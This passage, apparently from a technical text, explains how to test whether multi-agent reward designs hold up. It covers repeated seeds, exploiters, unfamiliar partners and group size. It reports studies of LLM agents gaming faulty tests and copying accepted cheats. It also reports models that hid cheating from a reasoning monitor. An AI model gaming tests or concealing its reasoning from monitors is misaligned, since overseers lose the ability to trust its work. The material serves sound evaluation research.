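The need for credit assignment probably depends on how much the agents' jobs differ. If each of $n$ agents adds a similar amount of independent noise to the score, the number of attempts needed to judge one agent's action grows in proportion to $n$. When all the agents do the same job with the same model, each attempt also provides $n$ times as much experience of that job, which roughly cancels the extra noise. A team reward therefore works most easily when the agents share a model and have similar roles. A team of a hundred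 specialists, each in a different role, would lose most of this benefit, and each role would need about eleven times as many attempts as in a team of nine. Zarov and colleagues doubt that giving every agent the same credit will be enough for teams of that size.

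## Testing whether a reward design holds

Training shows how one group behaved under a reward, with one learning algorithm and a particular set of random starting points. The deployed group may be larger, include agents the others never trained with, or keep learning, and any of these differences can undo a good result. Testing the agents one at a time isn't enough either, because some failures occur only when agents interact.

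### Agents that succeed alone and fail together

*Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* demonstrates such failures in two small grid worlds. A designer has a goal for the whole system, $F^*$, but has to give each agent $i$ a local goal, $\hat F_i$, that only approximates its part. Trouble arises when

$$\hat F_1,\ \hat F_2,\ \dots,\ \hat F_N \ \text{all hold, but}\ F^*\ \text{does not.}$$

In both worlds, an agent loses 1 for every step and gains 50 for reaching a target. The researchers trained the agents separately, as two manufacturers might, and then put them together.

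In the first world, two agents have to collect five coins along a quarter circle. One of them starts equally far from the coins at the two ends. If it heads for the lower-right coin, the other agent gets there first and stays ahead of it, collecting all five coins in 20 steps. In the second world, both agents have to pass through the same door to reach their targets. They start equally far from it, so they arrive together and block each other until time runs out after 30 steps.

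The researchers changed the step costs for the agents that planned their routes from known costs, so that the routes no longer tied. For the agents that learned by reinforcement, they changed what the agents observed. A coin now counted as further away if another agent stood on the path to it, and one of the agents near the door first got a target that sent it on a short detour. The agents then split the coins two and three, and the learners took 13 steps on average to get through the door and reach their targets. The chasing also appeared in 15 of 20 random coin arrangements, and the changes saved at least four steps on average.

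These repairs fix known faults. The researchers acknowledge that the chasing could return if two agents' paths to a coin meet only at the very end.

### Seven checks

A designer can look for such failures systematically. It makes sense to find out whether a result repeats before asking whether it survives a change in the group:

| Check | Failure it can expose |
|---|---|
| Train again from many random seeds | The rewards support several equilibria, some of them bad |
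| Use a different learning algorithm | The good result came from the learner rather than the reward |
| Measure what the reward left out | The group raised its score at the expense of something else |
| Retrain one agent to exploit the rest | One selfish member can live off the others' cooperation |
| Add unfamiliar partners | The agents' conventions work only among themselves |
| Change the size of the group | The reward suits only one number of agents |
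| Remove the designed term after training | Cooperation lasts only as long as the incentive does |

### Repeating the training

A random seed fixes the chance events in a training run, such as the network's starting weights. In Devlin and Kudenko's game, agents without shaping reached the best outcome in 72% of runs, so a designer who trained them three times would have had a 37% chance of seeing no failures. If a share $p$ of runs fails, the chance that $n$ runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. When one run in ten fails, the chance of seeing no failures is 59% with five runs, and it takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

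The designer should also look at each run separately. If half the runs end with a score of 10 and half with 0, the average is 5, but no run scored 5. The designer should count runs that fail to learn anything, too. In the world with the door, training converged for only six of ten seeds, and in the coin world the researchers left one failed seed out of the evaluation. Leaving out failed seeds is reasonable when studying how a repair works, but a designer needs to know how often the whole procedure works.

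Changing the algorithm can matter as much as changing the reward. PPO agents, for example, stayed in a collapse that Q-learners escaped. Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020), in *SAT-MARL*, found a subtler case in a simulated factory, where up to eight agents carry items around a five-by-five grid of machines. Most cells have room for only one agent. The agents should finish quickly while avoiding collisions and the wrong machines, staying on the paths, and freezing during an emergency signal.

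Their method, specification-aware training, turns each of these requirements into a term of the reward. An agent gets 1 for each finished task and loses 0.1 per step, 0.2 for operating a machine, 0.1 for leaving a path, 0.4 for a collision and 1 for ignoring an emergency. The researchers tested the emergency signal separately. Without it, the penalties reduced violations among four independent Q-learners and didn't slow the work. With eight agents, the penalties still reduced violations, but the work took longer.

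The researchers also trained eight agents on a shared team reward with QMIX and VDN, a simpler related algorithm. QMIX agents committed the most violations, both when the reward covered only the work and when it included all the penalties. VDN agents committed fewer violations than the independent learners under the work-only reward, but more under the full reward. A designer who had compared the algorithms under the work-only reward would have picked VDN, which was the wrong choice for the full reward.

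### Measuring what the reward left out

Violations in the factory were easy to count because the specification listed them. Other side effects are unexpected, like those of the workers who shifted income between tax periods or the language-model teams that stopped reporting problems to people. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends that designers record plenty of behaviour that the reward doesn't cover. It also recommends ablation, which means removing one term of the reward at a time and training again. This can show whether a single term has an outsized effect on behaviour, or whether the agents are exploiting it.

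Ablation can't determine which reward is right, because several versions may perform equally well on every available measure and still reflect different ideas of what the system is for.

### Retraining agents to exploit the rest

On the road with twelve potential drivers, difference rewards lead five agents to drive, for a total payoff of 25. Suppose somebody retrains $k$ of the twelve on their own payoffs of $10 - n$. These selfish agents all drive, at least up to $k = 9$, and the others take whatever is left of the five places:

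| Selfish agents ($k$) | Users | Total payoff | Average for selfish agents | Average for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 25 | – | 2.08 |
| 1 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 16 | 2 | 0 |

The total stays at 25 until $k$ exceeds five, even though the selfish agents already hold every place when $k$ reaches five. The equality metric doesn't change either, because five agents get 5 each and seven get nothing with or without exploitation. To detect the exploitation, the designer has to track each agent's payoff over many runs. If all twelve agents have difference rewards and chance decides who drives, each averages about 2.08, whereas a selfish agent gets 5 every time.

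An owner of all twelve agents might not care who drives, as long as the total payoff is 25. But if twelve firms own one agent each, any firm can raise its average payoff from 2.08 to 5 by being the first to switch to a private reward. Once enough firms switch, the road is congested again. The toll of 4.5 passes this check because it was set for selfish drivers.

A real check for exploits requires training an agent to find them. If the agent succeeds, that proves a weakness, but training can also miss an exploit that exists. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) trained "exploiters" for up to a billion steps to maximise their own return in a single test. Some did badly because their opponents were strong, which made it hard to learn to exploit them. Others did badly in the commons game and Clean Up because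 selfish behaviour brings little return where the group has to cooperate. Since an exploiter can fail for different reasons, its failure is only mild reassurance that a reward design holds.

### Unfamiliar partners

Agents that learn together can settle on habits that only work among themselves. Melting Pot, a test suite by Leibo and colleagues, checks for this by pairing the agents under test with unfamiliar "background" agents. The agents under test can train in a game as much as the designer likes, but never with the background agents. In some tests a few background agents join a group of the agents under test, and in others the agents under test are the newcomers. Leibo and colleagues compare the designer's position to that of a self-driving car company, which can't know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic.

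Some agents were trained on their own rewards, and "prosocial" versions were trained on shared rewards. Overall, the prosocial agents did worse with unfamiliar agents. In a version of the Stag Hunt, some prosocial agents scored about as well as selfish ones during training, but they had learned only to cooperate, and defectors exploited them in the tests. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents did significantly better than agents acting at random. A team reward can therefore produce useful behaviour that selfish agents never learn, but it can also produce a weakness that training doesn't reveal.

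Another test fills every place in the group with copies of the same agent. In a game about running chemical reactions, one algorithm did well in training and with unfamiliar agents but badly in this test, because some of its agents had learned specialised roles that depended on others to do the rest. The Clean Up groups that split into eaters and cleaners would also do badly, since a group of only eaters has nobody to clean the river.

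The suite can also measure how well the strangers do. They usually earned more when they met prosocial agents. In Chicken, where two defectors get the worst outcome, prosocial agents raised the strangers' average return a great deal but made their returns slightly less equal. Leibo and colleagues think the inequality arose because not every stranger found a prosocial agent to exploit.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) kept this procedure, and the suite now has more than 250 tests. A contest based on it showed that a test can still be gamed when partners are held back. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed the entries of 23 teams on 51 held-out tests. The winner used fixed, hand-written rules for particular games. The top entries were also more likely to score well in tests that didn't call for cooperation, while some lower-scoring entries were better at cooperating.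 Averaging over all tests can therefore reward an agent for avoiding cooperation, the skill the contest was meant to measure. Breaking the scores down by what each test demands would help, though someone has to label those demands correctly.

The Concordia contest, a successor for language models, tests agents in written scenarios such as haggling, organising a strike or negotiating an alliance between villages. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the 25 teams' agents. The agents particularly struggled to persuade others and discourage antisocial behaviour. All of them ran on a small model from 2024, so the score is weak evidence about today's models. The more lasting finding is that several participants scored much higher on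 the scenarios they had used for development than on the 14 held-out ones.

A warehouse operator whose robots interact only with each other can skip most of these tests. It should still run a few, because it will eventually replace some of the robots with a newer version that the old ones have not trained with.

### Changing the size of the group

Willis and colleagues' harvesters collapsed once there were five of them, so a designer can't assume that a slightly larger group will behave similarly. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) finds similar jumps among language models playing a simple coordination game. The effect of size is non-linear and differs between models. Above a critical size, the starting conditions reliably determine which of several competing equilibria the group reaches. Chance plays a larger part in smaller groups, so testing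 them probably requires more seeds.

Larger groups may also follow their majority more strongly. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how likely an agent in a group of 20 to 500 is to adopt an opinion, given how many others hold it. As groups grew, the majority's influence stayed the same or increased slightly, while the agents' own leaning towards one opinion tended to weaken. The pattern was otherwise the same at every size, which suggests that tests on a few dozen agents can be informative about hundreds, though they may slightly understate the risk in larger groups.

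### Removing the designed term

Designers sometimes hope that an incentive will only be needed until the agents have learned to cooperate. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, tested this with a planner that paid or fined two learners. It chose its payments by looking one learning step ahead, and it led the learners to cooperate in three games. After 4,000 episodes the researchers switched it off and let the agents play another 4,000:

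| Game | Payoff when both cooperate | Payoff for a lone defector | After the planner stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 2 | both keep cooperating |
| Chicken | 3 | 3.5 | one or both defect |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 4 | one or both defect |

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains the difference in terms of Nash equilibria. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the original Stag Hunt, but in the other two games it is an equilibrium only while the planner is active.

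The amount of reward and punishment the planner gives out is a poor guide to whether the agents still need it. At first it rewarded cooperation. Once cooperation became common, it switched to punishing defection, which required less intervention. Hardly anyone defected, so the amount it gave out fell towards zero. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, continued cooperation still depended on the threat of punishment.

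This check matters only if the agents keep learning after deployment, because agents with fixed policies behave the same way whatever rewards they receive.

### Cheating that spreads

Reward hacking can spread through a group when one agent discovers a trick and others copy it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes bad behaviour that seems to have spread through a swarm of agents partly via a message board. It is unclear how much the behaviour spread this way, because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat.

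*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) avoided this ambiguity by controlling what the agents saw. In 17 preregistered experiments, 20,111 agents based on six frontier models worked on programming problems. Each problem had one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. The models didn't change during the experiments, so any spread of cheating came from what the agents read.

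When agents of the main model worked alone, 7% cheated. When they were shown a record of their teammates' work that contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Other models reacted similarly. Seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated and, when shown an accepted cheat, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

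Rejecting the cheat only partly stopped other agents from cheating. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the cheating rate from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat shows other agents that cheating is allowed and how to do it, and that a rejected one still leaves them working code to copy. Removing rejected cheats from the record is an obvious next step, but Vaid has not yet tested it.

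Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted in the record. Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests.

Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The evidence that cheating carries over to new tasks is weaker. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. But the difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

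These results show that testing one agent at a time can understate how much a group will cheat. Such a test would put the main model's cheating rate at 7%. But if sixteen agents each cheat independently at that rate, at least one will cheat in 69% of teams. If an automatic check accepts that agent's work, most of the others may follow. Evaluators should therefore let an agent see the graded work of others, including a planted example of cheating.

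A test of a reward design should also use the exact instructions of the deployed system. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen another agent do it. Vaid's cheating rates may not carry over to other work, since every task was a programming problem that no agent could pass honestly, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

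### Behaviour that no test has seen

No finite set of tests can rule out a new group behaviour. In hide-and-seek, box riding appeared only after 380 million episodes, so a tester who stopped at 300 million would have missed it. There are also many groups to test, since 20 policies can fill a group of eight in more than two million ways. Even when tests find no failures, they only limit how often failures are likely to occur. After 300 independent episodes without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, which would mean about ten failures a day in a system that runs 1,000 episodes daily.

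A proof can cover every case that meets its assumptions, but it may not hold outside them, as the example of the driver with two followers showed for difference rewards. A designer can also stop the agents from learning after deployment. This removes one source of unexpected behaviour, though the agents may still meet new partners and conditions.

The usual reply is to keep watching the system and revise the reward when something goes wrong. Gilbert and colleagues argue that passing a fixed threshold is not enough for systems that learn, and propose that designers maintain a document called a Reward Report. It records what the designers want, which measures they optimise, which they only monitor and which alternatives they rejected. It also sets out how often to review the system and what should trigger a change, and logs changes. For the toll road, a trigger might be more than six drivers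 for several days in a row.

Gilbert and colleagues also want designers of systems with many learning agents to show that losses can't spread beyond a set limit. They conceded in 2022 that theory could not yet support the documentation this would need.

Revising a reward design after deployment has drawbacks, most obviously that somebody has to suffer the failure first. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms reacted to each other and briefly wiped out about a trillion dollars. Where harm can happen that fast, a system needs automatic limits as well as people who monitor it.

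Changing a reward can also disrupt agents that had been working well. Ritz and colleagues added some of their factory penalties partway through training, and violations and completion times jumped after each addition. The researchers also made the agents explore more at those points, which may explain part of the jump. The independent learners recovered and ended up fast, with few violations, but the VDN agents ended up hardly any faster than VDN agents that had faced all the penalties from the start.

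The late change did help the agents finish their work. Six agents that faced every penalty from the start learned to obey the emergency signal but couldn't finish in the 50 steps allowed, while agents that learned the work first did both. In a real factory, though, the jump in violations would mean collisions, so the designer should retrain the agents in simulation before updating those in the factory.

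A revised reward is a new design, so in principle it needs all seven checks again. At 29 runs per check, that takes about 200 training runs. This many runs is practical for a grid world, but not for a team of large language models, where Zarov and colleagues couldn't afford even one important control.

If monitoring catches a problem and the designer adds the measure that caught it to the reward, that measure is no longer an independent check, and the designer needs to find another one to monitor. Vaid points to earlier work in which researchers trained models against a monitor that read their reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating, but their written reasoning no longer revealed it.
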